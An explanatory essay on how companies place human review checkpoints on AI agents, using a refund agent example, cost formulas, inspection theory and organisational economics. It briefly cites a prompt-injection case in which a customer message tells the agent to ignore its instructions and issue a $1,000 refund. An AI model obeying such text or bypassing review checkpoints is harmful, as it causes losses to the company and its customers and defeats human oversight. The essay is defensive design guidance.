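# Where companies place human review of AI, and who decides

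## Review checkpoints and the levels at which companies decide on them

Human review of AI means that a person checks, approves or can stop what an AI system produces or does. Companies apply it both to systems that only give advice, such as a model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, and to AI agents. Agents are programs, now usually running on a language model, that plan a task and carry it out over several steps, acting on other systems as they go. Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent can change a customer record or make a payment, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone reviews them.

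A company that reviewed everything its agents did would get little benefit from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, stating that human approval of each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of actions. Companies therefore choose *review checkpoints*, defined points at which a person must check, approve or be able to stop an AI project, output or action. They have to decide where in the life of a project, and on which cases, review belongs, and whether the team that builds and runs the application or the company's leadership should make that decision.

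### One project, from proposal to operation

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle refund claims. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the refund policy, sets an amount and pays it. DeepL, a translation company that also sells agents, describes a similar agent that checks a customer's subscription against company policy, then calculates and processes the refund. The team using it can add a pause for human approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent has grown.

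The earliest checkpoint is approval of the proposed use, before anyone writes code. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued in 2020, describes Mastercard's procedure. Mastercard first gives each proposed AI activity a risk score that accounts for the data sources and the effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a Governance Council, whose members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers, data scientists and people from the business. Low-risk projects go on to model development without that review.

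Approval can also cover only part of the proposal. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and technology, describes how the automation company Dayos prepared an agent for its own IT help desk. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent does not handle about 10% of tickets, including security changes. The retailer might likewise keep any claim that mentions an injury away from its agent.

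At the design stage, reviewers can look at what the agent will be able to do. The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels go through a lightweight process, the middle ones an impact assessment, and the highest an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. For a refund agent, reviewers would want to know where the software enforces its limits. A customer's claim is untrusted text, and OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, therefore recommends that fixed rules determine which requests need a person. A language model that has read the same untrusted text should not make the final decision. A rule such as "refunds above $200 wait for approval" belongs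 in the payment software, where the customer's wording cannot affect it.

Companies can test the checkpoints as well as the agent. IMDA advises them to test whether an agent sends cases for human approval when it should. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for testing the whole review arrangement, which it calls an "oversight policy". The method runs the agent on representative tasks and selects the cheapest policy that meets the company's reliability and risk requirements. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to select it. Whoever decides whether to launch then has evidence about the agent and its reviewers working together, as they would after launch.

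Companies can make that decision in stages. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding agents in October 2025, it gave them first to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. It set up central logging during this phase, before opening the tools to other agencies. The retailer could start with claims under $50 and require new approval for each extension.

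Once the agent is running, checkpoints attach to individual cases. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common patterns, and the refund agent could use all of them:

- **Approval before an action.** The agent prepares a $600 refund and a clerk releases or rejects it.
- **Review of exceptions.** The agent pays on its own unless a trigger halts it. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists the things a company has to specify here: the classes of output, the confidence thresholds and the kinds of failure that send a case to a person. OpenAI adds repeated failure, for instance when the agent still cannot tell what the customer wants after several attempts.
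- **Review after the action.** Someone reads a sample of finished cases. Dayos lets its agent close 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with no engineer involved, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly.

Dayos can rely on audits for those tickets because every action in the group is reversible. Refunds are harder to reverse. If an audit finds a run of $15 overpayments, the retailer can correct the rule but probably won't recover the money. The most obvious trigger for review, a limit on the amount, also misses some errors because the agent sets the amount. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the payment is zero, which is below any limit, so nobody reviews it. To find those errors, the retailer would have to sample refusals or give customers a way to reach a person.

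When the agent changes, the earlier checkpoints apply again. IMDA suggests a light review for small edits to the agent's instructions and a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy. If the retailer replaces the underlying model, its launch tests were done on a different system from the one it now runs.

### In, on and over the loop

A common shorthand describes where a person stands relative to the system's "loop" of decision and action. A person *in the loop* approves each action. At Bank of Singapore, for example, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and designated staff validate and approve them. A person *on the loop* watches the system work and can intervene. PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route during the trip. People *over the loop* set limits and review overall results without following single cases.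 The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No one checks each one, but Grab keeps reviewing how well the model performs.

Official usage of these labels varies. PDPC treats "over" and "on" as the same and classes Grab's system as "out of the loop". *Key terms*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, also uses "in", "on" and "out". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* has "human-in-command" as its third term instead of "out". An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that it keeps a human in the loop unless the company also says which cases reach that human and whether he or she can stop them.

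One application can combine these arrangements. The retailer could have clerks approve large refunds, a supervisor watch a live feed with a stop button, and a manager review monthly totals for everything else.

### The placement decision and the sign-off

A *sign-off* is a reviewer's recorded approval of a single case, change or release, such as a clerk's approval of a $600 refund claim. The *placement decision* is the earlier choice of where checkpoints sit, which cases reach them and who staffs them. In this example, someone decided that $600 claims would go to a reviewer and $150 claims would not, and that the reviewers would be clerks rather than accountants. The placement decision affects every claim, including those that never reach a clerk and so don't benefit from the clerk's care.

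Developers can decide where to place human review without noticing. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, an approval checkpoint is one setting on a tool, `needsApproval: true`. With the setting on, the software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, waits for someone to approve or reject, and then resumes the same run from its saved state. A developer who leaves the line out has also decided where to place review, quite possibly alone and with no record of the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues against this, treating the boundary for human reapproval as a deployment decision that the system's design should make explicit and open to audit.

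Reviewers can also shift the boundary by approving future actions in advance. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks permission before it edits a file, and that permission lasts until the end of the session. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. AWS calls such standing approvals "persistent trust grants" and points out that people then exercise judgment when they grant the approval, not before each action. It recommends tying every grant to a specific command or resource, keeping it revocable, and never approving a whole class of operations at once. If the retailer's clerks had a button marked "always approve for this customer", they too would be deciding where review happens.

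Adding checkpoints does not always increase control. AWS warns that when every action is sent to a person, people start to approve actions without properly reviewing them. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) makes this risk worse. Decisions about where to place checkpoints also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favours relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, which means someone has to judge when an agent has shown enough reliability.

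### Who can make the placement decision

The project team and its immediate manager are closest to the work. In IMDA's illustrative division of duties, product teams define an agent's design and requirements, plan phased rollouts, and test and monitor it. The next level is the business function that owns the process. At PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight of a report-drafting agent, while risk specialists advise on controls and a separate unit builds the system. A central AI office or committee works across projects, as Mastercard's council does for projects with high risk scores.

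Executives and the board are above all of these levels. Under the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. An executive could take that responsibility without choosing a checkpoint. The guidance on agents from Governance Institute of Australia (2026) has a separate part for boards, which includes questions for directors.

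IMDA's division of responsibilities does not settle which level of a company decides on a review checkpoint. It groups board members, top executives and department heads together as "key decision makers", who define permitted uses and escalation processes. A $200 refund limit could be theirs to set because it is an escalation process, or the product team's because it is also a design requirement.

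Many organisations now have a chief AI officer, an executive responsible for AI across the organisation, but the title does not determine the officer's powers. These are unusually clear in US federal agencies because a government memo of April 2025 specifies some of them. According to OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, every agency must name a chief AI officer, and human oversight is among the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the officer can waive one or more of these safeguards but must publish the waiver. A retailer's chief AI officer may have a similar power or may only give advice.

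Suppose that managers at every level of the retailer take an interest in the refund agent. The project manager knows the claims, having read a few hundred old ones, and could set the limit at $200, send any claim with a suspicious photograph to a person, pick the two clerks who will review them and raise the limit after a quiet month. The chief AI officer knows much less about the claims but can see the company's other agents, including perhaps one that issues store credit to the same customers. That officer could require human approval whenever any agent pays out more than $100, demand test results before launch, or reserve the right to approve any increase in a limit.

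The board could set the total loss from automated payments that the company will tolerate in a year, though it would be unlikely to debate a limit for single claims. It could also rule that only a person may refuse a claim on suspicion of fraud, and ask for regular figures on how often clerks overrule the agent. Deciding whether the chief AI officer can overrule the head of customer service may matter more than any of the amounts. If the project manager's limit is $200 and the chief AI officer's is $100, then under the lower limit the same two clerks would review more claims, and the manager would have to pay for the extra hours.

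## Calculating where in a workflow review is worth its cost

A review checkpoint costs something every time a case reaches it, but it saves something only when the AI has made an error and the reviewer notices. Four quantities give a first estimate of whether it is worth having: the AI's error rate p, the catch rate d (the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects), the loss L from an error that gets through, and the cost c of reviewing one case. Reviewing a case saves p × d × L on average, so it pays when

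p × d × L > c

Suppose the retailer's refund agent gets 2% of claims wrong and each wrong payment costs $400. A clerk's review takes six minutes, costs $4, and catches 70% of the errors. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $400, or $5.60 a claim, which is more than it costs. If a better model halves the error rate to 1%, review saves only $2.80 a claim and no longer covers the clerk's time. It is still worth its cost on claims where a wrong payment would lose more than about $571.

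This assumes that reviewers can only help. In practice a clerk will sometimes refuse a valid claim that the agent had rightly approved. If reviewers overturn a share f of correct outputs, and each such mistake costs M, the saving shrinks by (1 − p) × f × M. Say a wrongly refused customer costs the retailer $100 in complaints and lost business. At a 2% error rate, clerks who overturn 1% of correct decisions reduce the saving from $5.60 to $4.62, and review still pays. If they overturn 2%, the saving is $3.64 and the checkpoint loses money, even though the clerks catch as many errors as before. (The formula adds up costs for the whole company, although wages and losses may fall on different budgets.)

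Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is better than immediate acceptance when the probability that the output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. These values differ between kinds of case. For example, a misread letter in a description does little harm, but a lost minus sign turns a payment into a receipt. Lonkar therefore concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of case.

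The review cost c varies at least as much as the error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. Where checking is much cheaper than producing the output, as when software copies fields from a form, a tool saves money even if someone reviews everything. In work that depends on judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding, so full review removes the benefit. The estimate of six minutes, or $4, for the refund clerk's review is plausible if the order, the photograph and the policy appear on one screen, but too low if the clerk has to look for them in three systems.

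### Inspection theory and its assumptions

Manufacturers worked on this problem decades before companies had AI to review. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises statistician W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule". If inspecting a part costs k1 and repairing a finished product with a bad part costs k2, the company should inspect every part when the defective share exceeds k1/k2, and none when it is lower. This is the rule above, assuming a perfect inspector. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Inspection would have paid if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. The company tested them all and lost about $17.76 per television.

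Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, extended the question to a whole production line, choosing both where to inspect and how much. They again found that the cheapest plan checks either everything or nothing at each possible inspection point. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, used this result to compare plans for an imaginary line with 48 stages. A batch cost $19,386 in quality losses with no inspection and $4,548 with a single inspection at the end. The best plan had four evenly spread inspection points and cost $3,580, so the final inspection alone achieved 94% of the possible saving. Doubling the number of points to eight raised the cost by only 2%, and moving the points slightly made little difference.

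That would help anyone placing checkpoints in an AI workflow, but Trippi's model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. Human reviewers of AI output do miss errors, and their measured catch rates vary widely. The all-or-none rule still holds with imperfect inspection if every claim has the same p, d, L and c, because the calculation then gives the same answer for each claim. But imperfect inspection makes it harder to choose where to inspect along a production line. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, found that conditions don't always divide into one range where inspection is worthwhile and another where it isn't.

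Deming's rule also assumes a stable defect rate, and that assumption fails more seriously. *AI Assurance* points out that a cloud provider can update a model and change its behaviour without any change to the customer's code. A company that reviewed nothing would not notice if p rose from 1% to 5%. Deming's "no inspection" still included enough checking to confirm that the supplier's process remained stable.

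The factory models also treat defects as independent, but an agent that misreads one clause of the refund policy will repeat the mistake on every claim the clause covers. Finding one error can therefore help reviewers find hundreds of others, a benefit of partial review that the all-or-none rule ignores. Finally, Deming assumed that a bad part would make the finished product fail its final test, whereas a refund error may go undetected because a customer who receives $400 too much may never mention it.

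### What overload does to the catch rate

The catch rate depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of the time that AI saves, uses a formula from search theory. The chance of finding an existing error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. If k is five minutes, the clerk's six-minute review catches 70% of errors, as assumed above, but a two-minute review would catch only 33%.

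Suppose two clerks have twelve hours a day between them for reviews, enough for 120 claims at six minutes each. Under the agent's current limit, they receive 120 claims a day, each with $400 at stake. At a 2% error rate, they prevent about $670 in losses a day, for $480 in wages. If the company lowers the limit, adding 240 claims a day with $100 at stake in each, and the clerks divide their time evenly, each claim gets two minutes. They now prevent about $475 a day, slightly less than their wages. The company reviews three times as many claims but prevents less loss, because most of the clerks' time has moved to claims where there is less to save.

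Fatigue and interruptions can also lower the catch rate without making reviews shorter. For a $400 claim with a 2% error rate, a review that costs $4 must catch 50% of errors to break even.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), when the number of cases times the review time each one needs exceeds the reviewer time available, some cases go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours examiners have for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. If the review load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

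Even fully rational reviewers may become less thorough under pressure. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose members choose which AI drafts to check. Time spent checking one draft delays every draft behind it, so as the queue grows, reviewers reserve checking for riskier drafts. In one calculation, a shift towards riskier work raised the error probability at which checking began from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong would no longer be checked. These results come from a model rather than a real team, but they suggest that telling overloaded reviewers to be more careful may not help much. The company would have to send them fewer cases, add staff or make each check quicker.

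### Before the last irreversible step

The refund agent could misread the customer's message, look up the wrong order, misapply the policy or miscalculate the amount. A check just after the order lookup can catch only the first two errors, while one just before payment can catch all four. A check after payment is too late because the money has gone. So the first placement rule is to review before the last step that nobody can undo. Trippi's result on final inspection supports this rule, at least for lines like the one in that model.

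The rule's result depends on how much of a mistake can be undone. Suppose the retailer can recover 60% of a wrong payment, perhaps by deducting it from store credit. Review before payment then protects only the remaining $160. It saves $2.24 a claim, which is less than the $4 it costs, so a later audit is the better choice.

Auditing every paid claim would lose money, though, because reading each one costs $4 and would recover only $3.36 on average (0.02 × 0.7 × $240). Auditing a sample can do better because agents repeat their mistakes. Once an auditor finds one overpayment caused by a misread clause, they can use the payment records to find others with the same cause.

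*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on automating software and security work, ranks reversibility first among five criteria for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of harm, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. If a decision must come faster than a competent person can review it, human approval is not an option, and the company has to choose between automating with other safeguards and not automating.

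Multiplying a possible loss by its probability gives poor guidance when the loss is unlikely but very large and permanent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that review cannot substitute for prevention against irreversible harm. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors still lets 30% through. If the refund agent has no reason to delete customer records, the retailer should withhold that permission instead of asking a clerk to approve deletions.

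Some evidence from practice supports a single late checkpoint. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by people who use the AI agent OpenClaw and found that checks before or after a run worked well for users, while approvals during it caused trouble. Users complained when the agent asked about steps they had already approved, or asked somewhere they could not answer. One user kept a single rule for outgoing messages: "nothing sends without a human." The posts show which arrangements users found tolerable, but not how many errors those arrangements caught.

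### Routing by value and confidence

The formula supports routing work to review by value, because review is worth its cost only when the loss at stake exceeds c ÷ (p × d). That limit is about $286 for a 2% error rate and $571 for 1%, so it should rise as the agent gets better and fall as it gets worse.

Value thresholds are easy to enforce but measure the loss imperfectly. A retailer that wrongly refuses a $30 claim may lose a customer worth much more. The price of the order is a safer trigger for review than the payment the agent proposes. Customers who discover the limit may split one large claim into several small ones, and the software would have to add up each customer's claims to detect this.

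Routing by confidence sends a case to a person when the AI is likely to be wrong. If an error costs $400 and a $4 review catches 70% of errors, review saves money on average when the chance of error is above 1.4%. The retailer would therefore review any claim on which the agent is less than 98.6% confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment with human fact-checkers also supported letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

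But the rule depends on accurate confidence scores. Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence on a group of claims and is wrong on 4% of them. The rule skips these claims, although reviewing each one would save $11.20. A false score can also lead a reviewer to check less in the cases that do get reviewed. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI model acted as the reviewer and checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, it let none through.

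A score can be useful for ranking even when its stated probabilities are wrong. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that allows each action an agent proposes, denies it or sends it to review. Part of the system scores the documents an agent submits as evidence, such as a change approval. In tests on synthetic data, the score separated good documents from bad ones very well (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the scores were off by about 23 percentage points on average when read as probabilities. The researchers therefore used a cut-off instead of treating the score as a probability.

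The retailer could do the same by grouping claims by score, auditing some from each group and using the errors it finds to set the cut-off. It would need to score whole claims, since Lonkar warns that accurate confidence in single words does not guarantee accurate confidence in a document.

Cautious routing can send people cases that don't need review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested their system on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. It wrongly allowed none, but it sent to review 30 of the 80 cases that two human annotators would have allowed outright. The language model Gemma 4 made only four mistakes on the same set and wrongly allowed none either. This casts some doubt on AWS's advice that fixed rules should decide which requests need a person. However, the researchers did not test Gemma on their adversarial cases, where fixed rules have the clearest advantage.

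### Before the AI ranks or filters the options

A check at the end works only if the error is still visible there. Trippi notes that inspectors may find a defect easily before the product's outer casing goes on, but not at all afterwards. Ranking and filtering can also hide errors. Suppose the refund agent scores 300 claims for fraud and passes the 20 most suspicious to a clerk. The clerk never sees a fraudulent claim that the agent ranked 150th, so the catch rate for that error is zero.

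The remedy is to put review before the ranking, but reading all 300 claims would cost $1,200 and leave the agent with little to do. A cheaper option is for a person to approve the ranking criteria in advance and for clerks to read a random sample of the claims the agent set aside. If the agent wrongly clears 2% of claims, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one of these errors.

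An agent also filters evidence within a single case when it summarises that evidence for the reviewer. A refund clerk who sees only "customer reports minor damage" is unlikely to notice that the customer also reported an injury. Lonkar recommends showing reviewers the original image beside the value the system extracted from it, so that they can reject the system's reading.

### Designing checkpoints before launch

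If the refund software looks up the order, decides and pays in one operation, it cannot hold a claim for a clerk to review. Adding a checkpoint later means changing the payment process, the customer messages and probably the staffing, so it is more practical to design checkpoints at the start of a project.

Staffing is the easiest part for teams to overlook. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into agents, treats a trigger for human review and the number of reviewers as one decision. The average wait for a reviewer must be shorter than the time in which someone could still undo the action. In the paper's example, an agent places purchase orders, and any order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a procurement manager. If nobody answers, the system refuses the order.

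Waits rise sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. By SARC's formula, if two clerks can each review ten claims an hour, the average wait is 11 minutes when 16 claims arrive an hour and 56 minutes when 19 arrive. If a refund claim isn't reviewed in time, holding the payment is probably a sensible default, because an automatic refusal would punish customers for the retailer's staffing.

Some measurements can also be made only before launch. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend comparing the load on the existing manual process with the average human time that AI-assisted cases take and how much that time varies. In their example, AI cuts the average from 60 minutes to 51, yet queues get longer at low and moderate workloads. Most cases are quick, but an occasional missed error requires a long repair that delays other cases.

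The objection to early design is that nobody knows p or d at the start. Trippi thought that collecting such data might be the hardest part of using the factory model. First thresholds will therefore be guesses, and a company can replace them with measurements by introducing the checkpoints in phases:

1. Observe. Clerks decide every claim as before, while the company records amounts, errors and the time each claim takes.
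2. Shadow. The agent proposes decisions and the review rules run in the background, recording which claims they would have stopped. Clerks still decide everything. The retailer learns at this stage whether its limit would send the clerks 120 claims a day or 360.
3. Selective enforcement. The agent pays one kind of low-value claim itself, and the rules hold the exceptions for a clerk. Clerks continue to decide all other claims.
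4. Broad enforcement. The rules govern all claims that the agent may handle, and clerks see the cases the rules select plus an audit sample.

VeriWeave's design includes a shadow mode for new rules and, before a rule takes effect, shows the company which past decisions it would change. Queue length and reviewer load should help the company decide when to move to the next phase. If the queue grows every week, the threshold is too low for the staff available. A short queue is harder to interpret because clerks may be approving claims without reading them, so the company also needs to track minutes per review. Neither queue length nor review time shows what share of errors reviewers catch, because a missed error looks like a correct case in the log. To measure that share, a second person has to recheck some of the approved claims.

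A short run without errors is not enough evidence to stop reviewing a class of cases. By Lijo's formula, the retailer would need 209 audited claims in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 1.4% break-even point. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, which is low enough to drop review, would achieve such a run only about one time in eight. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) requires a similar run of consecutive approvals and restarts the count after any rejection. On its assumptions, a person would give an average of 202 approvals before an agent could write documentation unsupervised, and 965 before it could change business logic. It requires review of irreversible actions no matter how many approvals an agent has received.

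Review also has benefits beyond correcting errors. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a workflow with time for only one expert review per period. Each review can correct an error, give the expert practice and provide feedback that improves the AI, so the review that saves the most today may not be the best choice over several months. A retailer that stopped reviewing small claims would save $4 on each, but its clerks would get less of the practice that helps them spot the agent's mistakes on large ones.

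## Why the decision falls to project teams or to leadership

Whoever places a checkpoint usually answers for only one of the budgets that the cost rule adds together. Suppose the refund team pays the clerks' wages, while three quarters of every wrong payment is charged to another department. At a 2% error rate, reviewing a claim costs $4 and saves the company an average of $5.60, a net gain of $1.60. Only $1.40 of that saving goes to the refund team, so the team skips review. On these numbers, it would choose review only if it bore more than 71% of the loss.

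Leadership can make the opposite mistake. An executive who fears bad publicity might require human review of every output from every agent. For an agent with a 0.5% error rate, review saves $1.40 per claim and costs $4, so the rule wastes $2.60 per claim. The executive may never notice, because the reviewers' wages come out of the teams' budgets.

The company could also change who pays. If the refund team bore the whole loss, its calculation would match the company's. Having leadership pay for the clerks would work less well, because review would then be free to the team. The team would want review even for the agent with the 0.5% error rate, since it would still save the team 35 cents a claim.

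Some losses fall on people outside the company, such as customers who give up after a wrong refusal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that choose how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verification. When a firm bears almost none of the loss from failures, its verification spending falls towards the minimum. So even leadership that served the company's interests perfectly could review too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) argues that owners don't always buy too little verification. In its model, a small coordinated cut in verification can make society better off if firms share no common risk. If they do share one, shifting some spending from AI capacity to verification helps.

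### Formal and real authority

The level with the better incentives may know too little to choose well. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn the payoffs of several possible projects. The superior wants profit, while the subordinate also cares about things like career prospects and an easier job. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could be worse, and this gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

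For the refund agent, the superior could be the chief AI officer, the subordinate the project manager, and the "project" a rule about which claims go to a clerk. If the officer has formal authority, the company can expect this share of the best rule's value:

E + (1 − E) × e × α

Here E is the chance that the officer learns what each rule would do, and e is the chance that the manager does. The third quantity, α, is the share of the best rule's value that the company gets from the manager's favourite. If the manager has formal authority, the company can expect

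e × α + (1 − e) × E

The value of e differs between the two formulas, because a manager whom the officer may overrule has less reason to study the claims. Suppose the officer learns enough 30% of the time, and the officer's favourite rule is worth half as much to the manager as the manager's own. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, the manager learns enough 70% of the time under central authority and 85% of the time with the right to decide. If α is 0.9, the company gets 74% of the best rule's value under central authority and 81% under delegation. If α is 0.6, central authority is better, with 59% against 56%. (Aghion and Tirole also let the superior's effort vary, which this example holds fixed.)

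People with formal authority over a decision can have almost no real control over it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors are more likely to approve without checking when they have many subordinates or an urgent decision. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them and then have little choice but to accept it. An AI office that first sees the refund agent a week before launch is in a similar position. If three people in that office must approve the checkpoints of sixty agents, the project teams are probably the ones deciding where human review goes.

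The model also implies that some overload is good for the company, because a busy superior cannot interfere much and subordinates then show more initiative. This holds only where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, in which everyone knows what counts as wrong (embezzlement, for example) and more checking improves behaviour. Choosing checkpoints for a new kind of agent resembles the situation in Aghion and Tirole's model. Verifying that a team has switched on a required payment limit is closer to monitoring, so the case for leaving teams alone is no reason to skip such audits.

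Central authority can also lead managers to tell leadership less. In the example, the manager gets 0.5 of the possible benefit if the officer learns enough and imposes a rule, but expects 0.7 if the officer does not learn enough. A manager who finds that the agent often misjudges photographs therefore has a reason not to report it. If the officer's preferred rule gave the manager 0.8, the manager would gain by reporting the problem.

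An AI system can also acquire real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that this can happen when the system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a chief AI officer who picks one of three checkpoint plans drafted by a language model may have less control over the decision than it appears.

### Sending only exceptions upward

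Another reason to divide decisions between levels is that expertise is expensive. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a company in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, which managers often call management by exception. Workers and specialists in the model have no conflicting interests. The hierarchy exists because it would cost too much to train everyone to handle rare problems or to find the right expert for each problem.

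For AI projects, this means teams place checkpoints for familiar kinds of agent and refer unusual agents to a central office. The more the teams know, the fewer questions they refer and the more projects the office can support. Suppose each project raises ten questions about review a month, and a specialist has 150 hours a month and needs three hours to answer each question. If teams refer 10% of their questions, one specialist can support 50 projects. If they refer 30%, the specialist can support about 17. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises a similar question about how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

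*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) extends the theory to companies that let AI answer the teams' questions to save specialists' time. In this model, the number of workers each specialist can support drops suddenly when the company adopts the system. Because AI can answer questions, the company hires workers who know less, and more of the work then relies on AI guidance that specialists have to check.

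The team also has to recognise an exception before it can refer it. A project manager who doesn't realise that customer messages can contain instructions to the agent will treat a risky design as routine and not refer it. The company can reduce this problem with rules that need no judgement, such as referring every agent that can move money.

A company can also put someone higher up to evaluate other people's work, not only to handle referrals. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), the people at higher levels are those whose own work equips them to do this, and their reports affect the pay of the people they evaluate. On that view, the team running the store-credit agent might judge the refund agent's checkpoints better than a central office of generalists would, because the two agents handle similar claims.

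### One approval or several

A company may also require more than one level to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare how organisations combine the errors of decision-makers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project needs approval at every level in a hierarchy, but from only one decision-maker in what they call a polyarchy.

Suppose the project manager and the AI office each approve 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, 64% of good proposals pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good ones and 51% of bad ones pass. Which arrangement is better depends on how much good proposals gain and bad ones lose. The table assumes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good and earn $50,000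 each, and leaves out the cost of evaluation.

| Approval needed | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Total gain if each bad one loses $100,000 | Total gain if each bad one loses $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | $2.60 million | $1.40 million |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | $2.38 million | $2.02 million |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | $2.82 million | $0.78 million |

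A second mandatory approval is worth having when bad projects do serious harm, but it loses the company money when the harm is modest, because it blocks too many good projects. The same reasoning applies to the right to stop an agent, because if either the manager or the AI office can switch it off, both must in effect approve its continued operation.

A larger committee can reduce both kinds of error. A committee of three that decides by majority passes 90% of good proposals and 22% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than a single screener. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) states that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if their judgements were better than random. The cost of evaluation prevents this. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), every committee member evaluates every project, whereas the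 upper level of a hierarchy evaluates only the projects that the lower level has approved. For the 100 proposals above, the committee of three makes 300 evaluations and the two-level hierarchy makes 170.

The arithmetic depends heavily on whether the project team and the AI office make their mistakes independently. If the office relies on the team's own test report, a flaw in the report misleads both. If they always make the same mistakes, requiring both approvals lets through 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, the same as requiring one. A second approval is more useful if the office runs its own tests.

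### Central AI offices, budgets and reporting lines

In Aghion and Tirole's model, central control is better where a team's preferred choice could harm the rest of the company. Aghion and Tirole note that companies have traditionally decided advertising and union bargaining centrally and left manufacturing and purchasing to their divisions. By that reasoning, the refund team should set its own limit for reviewing a claim, and a central AI office should decide whether two agents may pay the same customer without a combined check.

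Who should decide on an unfamiliar project depends on who finds it unfamiliar. In Garicano's model, workers refer unfamiliar problems upward, while Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep the decisions they know well and delegate innovative ones. The theories seem to disagree because the project is unfamiliar to the workers in the first and to their superiors in the second. If the office has already dealt with twenty payment agents, the refund team should refer its first one to the office. If the agent is new to everyone, the team that works with it every day may learn fastest.

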